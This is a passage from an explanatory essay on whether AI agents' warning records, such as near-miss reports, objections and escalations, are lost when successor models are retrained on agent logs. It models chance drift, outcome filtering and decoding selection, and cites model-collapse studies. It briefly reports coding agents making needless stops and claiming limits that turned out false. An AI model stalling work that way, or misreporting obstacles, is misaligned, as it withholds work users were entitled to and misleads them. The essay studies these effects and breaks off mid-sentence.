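# Loss of rare warnings and dissenting records when models retrain on their own outputs

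## How an agent's warning becomes training data, and what it means to lose it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for most of an hour without human intervention. The software around it keeps a log. Developers increasingly train new models on the logs of earlier ones, because the logs are plentiful and show how tasks actually go. Most of the logs are routine, but a few contain an agent's report that something almost went wrong, a disagreement with an instruction, or a request that a human decide. Whether successor models lose those passages before anything else is an open question. No published experiment seems to follow a warning from the event to the successor, so each piece of evidence covers only one step of that process.

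### From the event to the successor model

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to move its customer records into a new format. The agent writes a migration script (a program that restructures a database) that begins by emptying a table. It runs the script on what the settings file calls the test database. The command fails only because another process has locked the table, and the error message shows that the address belongs to the live database. The agent corrects the setting, reruns the script on the real test copy, and every check passes. Its closing message reports that the migration is finished and adds one sentence warning that the settings file had labeled the live database as the test one, and that this nearly wiped the customer records.

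The stored record of such a run, with its instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and messages, is a *trace*. The event is a *near miss* because it could have caused harm but did not, through luck or late correction. If the agent had written that emptying the table first was a bad plan, the trace would hold an *objection*, a recorded disagreement with a plan, instruction or decision. It would still be an objection if the user had overruled it. If the agent had stopped and asked the database's owner what to do, that would have been an *escalation*, which means stopping to pass a decision or problem to a human or a more authoritative agent. Near-miss reports, objections and escalations are all *warning records*.

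The log must first be saved, and some logs never are. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who had installed a tool that ties each session log to a commit, a saved change to the project's code. When a user throws away everything the agent produced, there is no commit, and the log never reaches the dataset. If the user in the invented case had been alarmed by the warning and done the migration by hand, the warning would have been lost before any filtering. Nobody knows how many sessions end with all the agent's work thrown away. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions did, and each scored zero, the average success rating would drop from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

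Summaries can then leave out the warning. When a history grows too long for a model to take in at once, agent software replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as *compaction*. "Migrated customer table, fixed a connection setting, all checks pass" would be an accurate summary of the invented run, but it omits the warning.

A developer with millions of traces also has to choose which to keep, usually by *outcome label*, which marks each trace as a success or failure. The invented run passed its checks, so it stays. If the agent had escalated and the owner had taken a day to answer, the same filter might have classed the run as unfinished and dropped it. *Selection* is any step that is more likely to keep some traces than others. Even without selection, a random sample may miss this trace, which is called *chance loss*.

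The remaining traces are used for training. A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Training on a trace adjusts the model's internal numbers so that what the agent did becomes more probable in similar situations. Each trace changes the numbers very little. If ten thousand traces show an agent encountering an oddity and carrying on, and three show an agent reporting it, the net effect is to make carrying on more probable. Reinforcement learning, the other common method, has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more probable. It makes warnings more probable only if the score gives credit for them, or if they happen to occur in attempts that scored well for other reasons.

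The company then deploys the successor, whose runs produce new traces. One cycle of deployment, collection and training is a *round*. Losses can compound across rounds because, if the successor warns slightly less often, the next collection contains fewer warnings even before filtering.

### Who trains on traces

GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train models on inputs, outputs, code snippets and surrounding context from users of Copilot, its coding assistant. The change applies to Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out, but not to Business and Enterprise customers, who presumably run many of the systems where a near miss would matter most. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub had already tried the method on data from Microsoft employees and seen higher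 acceptance rates. Acceptance rate is a sensible measure for a product, but a warning that persuades a user to accept nothing would seem to earn no credit under it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also retrains on live use.

*Agentic Routing* (2026), a report by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, gives an example of what a stored record may contain. It describes a system that chooses which model should handle each step of an agent's run and logs the query, the state of the surrounding software, the model chosen, the execution trace, the outcome and the cost. These records train later versions of the chooser, and the company plans to use them to train specialist models as well. The outcome label comes from the environment, such as a passing unit test. The record has no field reserved for warnings, so a warning could survive only as ordinary text in the trace.

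Laboratories also run the loop on synthetic tasks. At Alibaba, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Qwen*, trained small models over several rounds. After each round, a larger model used the trained model's runs to create the next round's tasks, adding complications such as a sold-out flight. The smaller of their two models averaged 47.4 across seven sets of tool-use tests, against 23.8 for the model it started from. Because the users and tools were simulated, this is evidence that the loop builds skill, but it is little evidence of what happens to real warnings. The design is still relevant to warnings because success sometimes requires the agent to resist the user. Some simulated users make false claims, and the agent has to check them and follow the correct procedure anyway, as when a standard member of a loyalty scheme demands the cash compensation due to gold members.

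In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained an agent that operates a computer through its screen and command line, using an automatic verifier to judge whether each task was complete. They warn of "closed-loop degeneration" when a system trains only on data it generated itself. The general name for this danger is *model collapse*, the progressive loss of variety and accuracy when developers train models, round after round, on model-generated data. Experiments have found that the damage shows early in the *tail* of the distribution, the low-probability part that contains rare kinds of content.

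The remedy in *CUA-Master* is *fresh data* from outside the model line, namely software tutorials from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. The pipeline keeps footage of somebody visibly operating a program and cuts talking-head commentary and slide-only explanations. It would probably cut a presenter who looks into the camera and tells viewers to make a backup first. Fresh data can evidently restore variety in tasks without restoring any warnings.

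### How often agents stop, and why

The risk of losing warnings in retraining depends partly on how rare they were beforehand. Direct counts of warning records are lacking, and the nearest substitute is how often a coding agent stops to ask its user something.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about half a million interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the study, the rates appear only in a chart. Cosmic, a software company, reported in a blog post about the study that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and humans interrupted in 7.1%. A turn is one stretch of agent work following a user's message.

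Claude Code's reasons for stopping are more informative than how often it stopped. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. The last listed reason, at 11%, was to get approval or confirmation before acting. Only that one comes close to escalation, and much of it is probably routine. Most stops are questions about how to proceed, and no listed category covers warnings such as "this nearly went wrong" or "this plan is a mistake". However, Claude sorted the stops, and the list is not exhaustive, so some warnings may be in clusters too small to appear. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions.

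In *SWE-chat* the rate is much lower, a gap that Baumann and colleagues call surprising and leave unexplained. Claude Code asked for clarification in 1.4% of turns overall, and in 1.1% to 2.6% depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. An appendix that splits turns by type of request reports 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested and 6.8% when the user wanted it written. These higher figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate, so a range of one to seven percent is safer than any single number. Users pushed back after 39% of turns. Disagreement is therefore common in these logs, but most of it comes from users correcting the agent or reporting that its code does not work. These corrections can teach a model that it was wrong, but they are not examples of an agent raising a warning.

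Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates mixed teams of developers and agents and cites *SWE-chat*, by Baumann and colleagues, for the statement that agents "escalated between 1% and 3% of the time". *SWE-chat* counts clarifying questions, and its example is an agent confirming which workflow the user prefers. It also measures them per turn, while Herbold applies the rate to completed pieces of work. The simulation needed some number and this was the closest available, but it should not be cited as a measured rate of escalation. As a rough comparison, applying Anthropic's 11% share of approval-seeking stops to the 1.4% of turns in *SWE-chat* gives about 15 turns in 10,000, and most of those would not be warnings either.

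An agent's suggestion to stop can even be close to the opposite of a warning. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) is a case study of a human steering coding agents as they tuned kernels, small routines that a program's speed depends on. Claude Code asked the human 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. It also asserted a limit or an impossibility 126 times in its messages. Every large improvement came after the human asked a question that either moved the work to a different part of the system or rejected one of those claimed limits. A claim such as "This cannot go any faster" has the form of an objection, so an effort to preserve objections will also preserve some that, as in this project, were better overruled.

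Counts of stops can also understate the number of warnings. The agent in the invented case didn't stop to give its warning. It put one sentence in its closing message, which a count of clarifying questions would have missed. So the rate of warnings could be higher or lower than the stop rate. Occasions for the most serious warnings do seem rare, since Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible.

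### Three ways to lose a warning

A model line can lose a warning in three senses. The successor may no longer know about the specific incident, here the mislabelled settings file. Warning records may make up a smaller share of the training data. Or the model's *disposition to warn*, the probability that it raises a warning when the situation calls for one, may have weakened. The three are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others.

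Suppose the trace of the migration drops out of a sample while thousands of other near-miss reports stay in. The successor warns as readily as its predecessor did, but it has to rediscover the bad settings file, perhaps on a day when nothing has locked the table. Losing that record matters most to the company, and correcting the settings file would fix the problem better than any amount of training.

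The *share* of warning records in the training data can fall while their *count* stays the same. If one round's training set has 20 warning records among 10,000 traces and the next has the same 20 among 100,000, the share drops from 0.2% to 0.02% with no records deleted. Whether the model then behaves differently depends on whether training responds more to the share or to the count, which only experiments can settle. The share can also fall because better agents cause fewer near misses and so have fewer to report, even though they are just as disposed to warn. Researchers therefore have to measure that disposition by putting the model into situations that call for a warning, rather than by counting warnings in its logs.

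A model's disposition to warn can weaken even when every warning stays in the training data. A developer might train on all the warnings and then finish with reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks but not reports. The resulting model could recount the settings-file incident when asked and still run the next such script without comment. A model could also keep warning after the records are lost, because traces are not the only source of caution. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. A steady rate of warnings across several commercial models might therefore result from separate training of this sort, in which case it would not show what the models learned from the traces.

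### A version of the hypothesis that could turn out false

That rare things get lost is true of warnings, and equally true of obscure file formats. The hypothesis worth testing is that warnings decline faster than equally rare content that is not a warning. Write w₀ for the share of warning records in the first round's training data and c₀ for the share of some comparison content, chosen so that the two are equal, and write wₜ and cₜ for the same shares t rounds later. The hypothesis is then

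wₜ / w₀ < cₜ / c₀.

Suppose warnings and the comparison content both start at 20 per 10,000 traces. If three later rounds leave 5 warnings and 12 items of the comparison content per 10,000, the result points towards the hypothesis. If they leave 5 of each, the models are losing rare content in general, not warnings in particular. If they leave 12 warnings and 5 comparison items, the result counts against the hypothesis. Numbers this small would not settle the question either way, because if each of the 17 survivors were equally likely to be of either kind, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about one time in seven. The same test works for behaviour, by comparing how often the agent warns when a warning is due with how often it uses some rare command correctly when the task needs it.

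It is hard to choose what to compare warnings with. One option is runs that use an unusual database command, and a stricter one is runs that are equally messy but contain no warning. The stricter comparison is useful because warnings tend to occur in runs that went badly, so a filter that drops long, messy runs will remove warnings without responding to the warnings themselves. Compared with smooth runs, warnings would then appear to vanish first, and the comparison would not show why. Both comparisons are worth making, because the successor is short of warnings whether the filter responds to the warnings or to the messiness, and only the remedy differs. As a control, when traces enter the training set by blind sampling alone, warnings and their comparison content should shrink at the same average rate, so any consistent gap between them must have a cause other than sampling.

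## How finite samples lose rare records even when nothing is biased against them

Records can disappear by chance from a finite collection of traces, even without a filter, grader or preference. A neutral model of this chance loss provides a baseline for testing the hypothesis that warnings disappear first, because only losses greater than the model predicts would support the hypothesis.

### A loop without preferences

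Suppose that a deployed model produces a certain kind of warning in a share p of its traces, and that the developer collects N traces, each independent of the others. A single trace lacks the warning with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the whole collection lacks it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np).

The chance of collecting no such warnings depends almost entirely on Np, the number the developer should expect to collect. If Np is one, the chance is about 37%. At three it is 5%, and at ten it is roughly one in 22,000.

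The successor is then trained on the N traces. In the neutral model it copies frequencies exactly, so if K of the traces contain the warning, the successor produces it in a share K/N of its own traces. K averages Np, so this share averages p, but it varies by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyzes this loop for text and gives the variance as p(1 − p)/N for each round in which new text replaces the whole collection. If new text replaces only part of the collection, the share drifts more slowly.

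If K is ever zero, the successor never gives the warning, so its traces contain none and no later model gives it either. This holds as long as the loop is closed, meaning that nothing enters from outside, and the model gives zero probability to whatever its training data lacked. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that a closed loop of this kind ends, with probability one, in endless repetition of a single outcome. Any steady outside source, however small, prevents this and holds the long-run average at the source's own distribution, though with more noise than direct samples from the source would have.

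Take an incident type that occurs on average once in 1,000 traces, in a loop that collects 1,000 traces per round. The chance that it is missing after one round is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. For later rounds, treat each copy as the start of its own line of descent, with one copy on average in the next round. If q(t) is the chance that such a line has died out after t rounds, then

q(t + 1) = e^(q(t) − 1), starting from q(0) = 0.

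The probability that the incident has been lost is 0.37 after the first round, 0.53 after the second and 0.63 after the third, and it reaches 0.84 by the tenth. The expected number of copies is still one, because the incident appears in about six traces on average in the 16% of loops that still have it, and in none in the others.

If a million traces include 1,000 warning records, that count typically changes by about 32 in one round and by about 100 over ten, so most loops would end with between 900 and 1,100 warning records. The chance that the category disappears within ten rounds is about 0.84^1,000, or less than one in 10^70.

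Suppose each of the 1,000 warnings describes a different incident. After ten rounds of retraining, the total is still close to 1,000, but only about 160 of the incidents are left, most of them in several copies. A developer who only counted warnings would not notice the loss. Chance is therefore a serious danger to knowledge of particular incidents but a minor one to warnings as a class, at least when the class is this large. A larger collection makes the class less likely to shrink by chance, but it doesn't protect an incident whose expected count stays at one.

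The weakest assumption here is that records are independent. One bad configuration can produce twenty nearly identical warnings in an afternoon. If the records in every round came in bursts of 20, even a category of 1,000 would contain only 50 independent events. Its typical change over ten rounds would rise from about 100 records to about 450, so it would be more likely to disappear than its size suggests.

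### Genetic drift and iterated learning

Biologists have studied this process for nearly a century as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) describes the correspondence, in which gene variants take the place of words and each generation is a random sample, with replacement, from the one before. No variant has an advantage, yet in a finite population one eventually takes over and the rest disappear. Riis proves that the correspondence is exact for word frequencies when each round's data fully replaces the previous round's.

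Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested whether trained models behave this way, using Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The main model was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Each round trained a new model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks sampled from the previous one. After twelve rounds, the training text retained 20% of its original rare words for Darwin and 18% for Melville. The drift calculation, with no parameter fitted to the results, predicted the same two figures.

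A pretrained neural network lost fewer rare words than drift predicts. Le fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on its own output for ten rounds, starting each round from the original pretrained weights. The training text kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the predicted 33%. Le's explanation is that the pretrained weights act as a reserve outside the loop. In a further test on recent research abstracts, with 30% human text in each round, models that continued from their predecessor's weights predicted rare words worse than models that restarted from the pretrained weights. This suggests that a company that keeps training the same model would deplete this reserve.

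Other networks lose variety faster or more slowly than drift predicts. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) found that small sequence-generating networks lost it more slowly because they spread some probability onto items they had never seen. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster.

Research on how languages change helps explain these departures. *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use* describes *iterated learning*, in which people learn a language from the behaviour of others who learned it the same way. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish modelled the learners as Bayesian, meaning that each starts with prior expectations and revises them based on what it observes. They showed that if each learner picks a hypothesis in proportion to its revised probability, the chain of learners settles on the prior expectations,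 whatever the first learner knew. Reali and Griffiths later showed that such a chain, applied to word frequencies, is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model, with the prior in the role of mutation.

With a prior of this kind, types of record that have fallen to zero can return, and the prior determines which ones do. A successor built on a base model that already tends to flag hazards could keep giving general warnings even if its traces contained none. But no prior would supply the fact that one company's settings file mislabels its live database. Under iterated learning, as in the two worked cases, records of particular incidents are therefore most at risk.

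### The 2024 experiment and its limits

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought model collapse to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They too used OPT-125m, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block with 64 more, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine rounds and ran every experiment five times.

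They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. The first model, trained on the real articles, scored 34. When later rounds kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the models that kept some original data also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. In one example, by the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

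Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output has little resemblance to that distribution. Early collapse is the kind that matters for warnings, but average perplexity is a poor measure of it because most of any text consists of common words. The losses in the experiment also combined chance with selection, so it was not neutral in the sense used above. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations and drops the rest.

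Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the public alarm went well beyond the evidence. They count eight definitions of model collapse in the research and argue that deleting all earlier data after each round is unrealistic. They also point out that total collapse is slow. In the drift model, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome is left is proportional to the amount of data times the entropy, a measure of variety, of the starting distribution. For the 1,000 records in a million traces, the standard approximation gives an average wait of about 16,000 rounds before warnings either vanish or take over completely, which is more than any developer will run. But Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose rare content from the real data, and consider it unclear how much or how fast.

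### When the label survives and the typical content fades

In the model so far, a warning is either present or absent. An experiment with images suggests a less visible kind of loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rarer one at 20%. Each round used 128 images, 72 of them fresh real pictures and 56 from the previous generator. In one condition, they added random noise to the compressed codes behind the synthetic images before decoding them for the next round.

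After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. Zhang and colleagues also tracked typical bags, those the classifier scored at least as confidently as the median real bag. Their share fell to 57.4% of its reference value with the noise and to 81.9% without it. These figures are averages across runs. The share of typical bags ended below half of its reference value in 35% of runs with noise and 9% of runs without.

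The noise did not depend on what an image showed, but it had opposite effects on the two groups. In each round it moved some shirts across the boundary, so that they were classified as bags, and it scattered typical bags towards the edges of their class. Because those shirts were counted as bags, the total number of bags alone did not reveal the scattering.

The experiment used images, not text or agent traces, so applying it to warnings is an analogy. If the analogy holds, closing messages could contain a sentence beginning "Please note" as often as before, while that sentence changes from a report that the settings file mislabels the live database to general advice to test before deploying. Routine caveats would replace specific reports, and loose paraphrase from one model to the next would have the effect that noise had in the experiment. The analogy may not hold, because a language model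 can copy a database address exactly, whereas the image generator redrew every bag. A pool of 128 is also tiny compared with a company's logs, which makes chance losses unusually large. Still, the typical bags declined even though more than half of every pool was fresh and real. A count of messages that look like warnings would therefore be weak evidence that the warnings still contain the same information.

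### Replacing, accumulating and adding fresh data

The losses above are worst when each round's data replaces all earlier data instead of being added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Each model generated a new set of stories as large as the original, and the next model trained either on the new set alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. Error on held-out stories rose from round to round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

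Theory supports the result for simple models. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that in linear regression, with probability one, error grows without limit when new data replace the old, and that accumulating the data prevents this. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that in a related setting, where data accumulate in equal additions, error rises in the long run but never exceeds about 2.6 times that of the first model.

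Later work disputes how reassuring this is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the growing amount of synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image model whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

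Both definitions concern overall error, so they are of limited use for rare records. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. Under accumulation, the models kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, even though the photographs with glasses stayed in the training set. Accumulation keeps a record in the pool but doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce what it contains.

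Accumulation also dilutes. Suppose the first collection has 1,000 traces, 20 of them with warnings, a share of 2%. After nine more collections of the same size that contain no warnings, the pool has 10,000 traces and the same 20 records, a share of 0.2%. In general, after t such additions,

share = original share / (1 + t).

Additions dilute warnings as a class only if they contain a smaller share of warnings than the existing records. Under the neutral model, the additions would contain warnings at 2% on average, so the share would hold. Dilution of the class therefore needs a further cause, such as a filter, a successor that warns less, or better agents with fewer near misses to report. The record of a particular incident can be diluted without any such cause. If later traces never mention the incident again, its one record goes from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

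Whether dilution does harm depends partly on how the developer uses the pool. If the successor trains on all 10,000 traces, its training data still includes all 20 warnings, but it is unclear whether learning depends on their number or their share of the data. If the developer instead trains it on 1,000 traces drawn at random, the training set will contain about two of the 20 warnings on average, and about 12% of such sets will contain none. A later draw can recover the missing warnings because they are still in the pool.

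The loss becomes irreversible once the developer deletes old logs. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulated loops that keep data only from a fixed number of recent models. A longer window delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When each model instead trained on the original real data and data from all its predecessors, the decline soon levelled off, and only one of 100 runs collapsed completely within 500 rounds. Companies have good reasons to delete logs, including privacy, but a fixed retention period creates the kind of loop that eventually collapsed in the simulations.

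The third option is to add fresh data in every round. The table below shows results from Le's trigram models after twelve rounds on Darwin's text. The middle column gives the share of the original rare words still present in the training text, and the last column gives the growth in perplexity on human text.

| Training data in each round | Rare words kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model's text only | 20% | 7.7 times higher |
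| 10% fresh | 49% | 2.8 times higher |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 1.6 times higher |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 1.3 times higher |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 times higher |

Even the 10% row is far better than no fresh data. That much fresh text contained only 15% of the rare words on its own, so most of the 49% were words that entered through fresh text and that later models kept copying.

Accumulation and fresh data can also work together. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a training loop that keeps all earlier data and adds a mixture of real and generated samples each round, with no labels to distinguish them. They prove that for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the estimates eventually converge to the true values with any fixed share of real data above zero. If less than half of each addition is generated, the estimate of the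 mean improves about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, it improves more slowly, and the improvement becomes arbitrarily slow as the real share approaches zero. Their result covers the centre and spread of the distribution but not the survival of any one rare item.

In Gilestro's calculation, when real samples are a small minority, the overall variety of the data depends on how many arrive each round and hardly at all on their share of the total. Ten real samples per round preserve about 95% of the source's variety, however much other data there is. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more. If an item occurs once in 10,000 real samples, about 10,000 fresh ones are needed every round for a 63% chance that it appears at all, and it can still drop out in the next sample. In Gilestro's simulation, using a fixed amount of real data on one topic kept about half of that topic's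 rare items, while spreading the same amount over ten topics kept 7%. The same limit applies to the software tutorials in *CUA-Master*.

Traces from real deployments already contain a little fresh data, because error messages, file contents and users' replies come from outside the model. As long as the settings file in the invented case is wrong, another agent may run into it, and the incident can return to the data even if chance had removed it. But it returns as a warning only if the successor still reacts to the wrong address.

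A record can also become false because the world changes. Le built a test with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities, some of whom moved between rounds. When 30% of the data was fresh and each person had a 40% chance of moving per round, models that restarted from pretrained weights gave an outdated city for 8% of people. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights did so for 21%, although they also gave the correct current city for more people. The warning about the settings file can become outdated in the same way. Once somebody corrects the file, a model line that has retained the warning well may keep reporting a fault that no longer exists.

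## Why filters for success can remove warnings faster than chance does

Random sampling raises the share of warnings in a round's data about as often as it lowers it, and its relative effect shrinks as the collection grows. But a filter that passes runs with warnings less often than other runs lowers that share in every round, and collecting more traces doesn't reduce this effect.

The simplest training method of this kind is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. A developer has a model attempt many tasks, trains it to imitate only the successful attempts, and repeats the process with the new model. The filter doesn't check for warnings, so its effect on them depends on how often the attempts that contain them count as successes.

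### What a lower pass rate does over several rounds

Let w be the share of traces that contain a warning, a the pass rate of those traces, and b the pass rate of all others. The odds of a warning are the number of traces with one for every trace without one, or w / (1 − w). Filtering multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

new odds = old odds × (a / b).

If the successor copies the frequencies in its training set exactly, as in the neutral model, t rounds multiply the odds by (a / b)^t.

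Suppose 200 of 10,000 traces contain a warning, and 40% of those pass the filter, compared with 80% of the rest. The filter keeps 80 traces with a warning and 7,840 without, so the share with warnings drops from 2% to 1.01%. After five rounds it is about 0.06%. Equally rare content that doesn't affect the outcome, such as an unusual database command, would stay at 2%. In the terms of the hypothesis, w₅ / w₀ is about 0.03 while c₅ / c₀ is about 1. If equally messy runs without warnings also passed at 40%, they would decline just as fast, which would mean the filter was removing runs because they were messy, not because they contained warnings.

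These pass rates are invented, and no developer seems to have published real ones for runs with and without warnings. Even a much smaller gap would matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 warning records in a million traces, chance typically changed the count by about 32 in one round and 100 over ten. A filter that passed 77.6% of runs with warnings and 80% of other runs would remove about 30 warning records in the first round, which a developer could easily mistake for chance, and about 260 over ten rounds.

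The calculation also assumes that all warnings have the same pass rate, which is unlikely. A near-miss report in the closing message of a finished migration does not lower the run's chance of passing. An escalation in a test environment where no human answers leaves the task undone, so the run fails. Suppose that half of the 200 traces contain reports and pass at 80%, and the other half contain escalations and never pass. The average pass rate is again 40%, and the share again drops to 1.01% after one round. It then stays there, because only reports remain. After the first round, a developer who saw only the total could not tell whether all warnings were declining or escalations had disappeared.

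### The rate inside near-miss situations

The 2% share depends on how often near misses occur and how often agents report them. Suppose near misses occur in one trace in 30 and agents report 60% of them, which gives the same 2%. If the pass rates of 40% and 80% also apply among near-miss traces, the odds that an agent reports a near miss also halve each round.

| Rounds of filtering | Warnings as a share of all traces | Near misses that agents report |
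|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 1.01% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 0.51% | 27.3% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 4.5% |

The last column describes the disposition to warn. Training affects what a model does in a given situation but not how often the situation arises, so settings files will still mislabel live databases after near misses are dropped from the training set. When a successor encounters such a file, its behaviour depends mainly on what agents did in similar retained examples.

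The middle column is too low for a deployed model. Its figure of 0.06% assumes that the filter also makes near misses rarer from one round to the next. That could happen where a developer builds each round's tasks from the previous round's runs, as Lyu and colleagues did at Alibaba. If near misses instead keep occurring in one trace in 30 and agents report 4.5% of them, warnings make up about 0.15% of new traces.

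Filtering makes a model less likely to warn in a given situation only if silent runs in that situation pass more often than runs with warnings. Suppose that no silent run in a near miss passes, while 40% of runs with warnings do. Every near miss kept in the data then contains a warning, and a successor that copied these examples exactly would warn in every near miss. The share of warnings in the filtered data would still fall from 2% to about 1%, because 80% of routine runs pass. A developer who tracked only that share would think warnings were being lost, even though the model was becoming more likely to warn.

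This favourable case requires a grader that can detect when an agent fails to report a problem. A test that inspects only the final state of the database usually can't, because a near miss does no harm and the database ends up the same whether or not the agent reports it. If both runs finish the job, both pass. The filter does harm when it removes runs in which the agent stopped to ask and so never finished. If no run passes, with or without a warning, the training set contains no example of the situation, and the successor has to rely on habits from other tasks, most of which were routine.

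### Selection as an exponential tilt

The halving of the odds is an instance of a more general result about choosing among a model's outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, were thinking of image generators that offer a user several pictures and put the chosen one into the next training set. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. When K is large, the next model's probability for an output x approaches

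p(t + 1)(x) = p(t)(x) · e^(r(x)) / average of e^r under p(t).

After t rounds, an output's probability is therefore proportional to its original probability times e^(t·r(x)), a change called an exponential tilt. If the reward gap between two outputs is constant, every round multiplies the odds between them by the same factor. A pass-or-fail filter fits the formula if r is the logarithm of the pass rate. The gap between pass rates of 40% and 80% is then ln 2, or about 0.69. The tilt is gentler when K is small, because no output can become more than K times as probable in one round.

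Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The process therefore settles only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the first model gave some probability to outputs with the highest possible reward, the loop converges to exactly those outputs in their original proportions, so variety among them survives, at least with unlimited data. A warning therefore survives in runs that score as well as the best runs without one, but eventually disappears if including it lowers the reward even slightly.

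Ferbach and colleagues show that when every round includes data from a fixed source, the model stays within a bounded distance of that source while still favouring higher rewards. In the near-miss example, suppose that a tenth of the training examples in every round came unfiltered from the original model, which reported 60% of near misses. The reporting rate would then level off at about 11.5% instead of falling to zero.

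Keeping all earlier data protects less against filtering than against chance. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study a loop that adds new samples to everything it has collected, but accepts only those closest to a fixed target. They prove that, for bell-shaped distributions, the variance still shrinks to zero. It falls quickly at first, then more slowly, in proportion to a negative power of the number of rounds (a power law). The original data remain in the pool, but each addition dilutes them. The researchers are concerned with hospitals and banks that check synthetic data against their own narrow records. A grader that compares agent runs with a few model solutions might have the same effect, though the proof is for numerical data and doesn't directly apply to text.

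Selection can begin before any grader sees a run, in the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text. The beam search in the *Nature* experiment was an extreme case. Temperature is a more common setting. At a temperature of 1, the model's choices follow its own probabilities. Lowering the temperature to T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7 to generate agent runs for training, following the official recommendation for its model. At that setting, an option with a 2% probability appears about 0.4% of the time.

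Low temperature favours whatever is already more probable, so it can make warnings more common or less common. If a warning depends on a single choice and the model makes that choice 60% of the time, a temperature of 0.7 raises the rate to 64%. If the rate is below 50%, the same temperature lowers it. With the same filter as before and a temperature of 0.7 in every round, the rate of reporting near misses falls from 60% to about 0.4% in five rounds, compared with 4.5% with the filter alone. A real warning takes many words and more than one choice, so this example shows only how the two kinds of selection can reinforce each other. No experiment seems to have measured how decoding rules affect warnings.

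### Traits that the reward never mentions

Reinforcement learning moves probability towards high-scoring attempts by a different route, but similar arithmetic applies. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait as any property of an output that a scoring function can measure, and write ω for the factor by which a training step changes an output's probability. If an output's score s does not depend on which version of the model produced it, the change in the average level of the trait is

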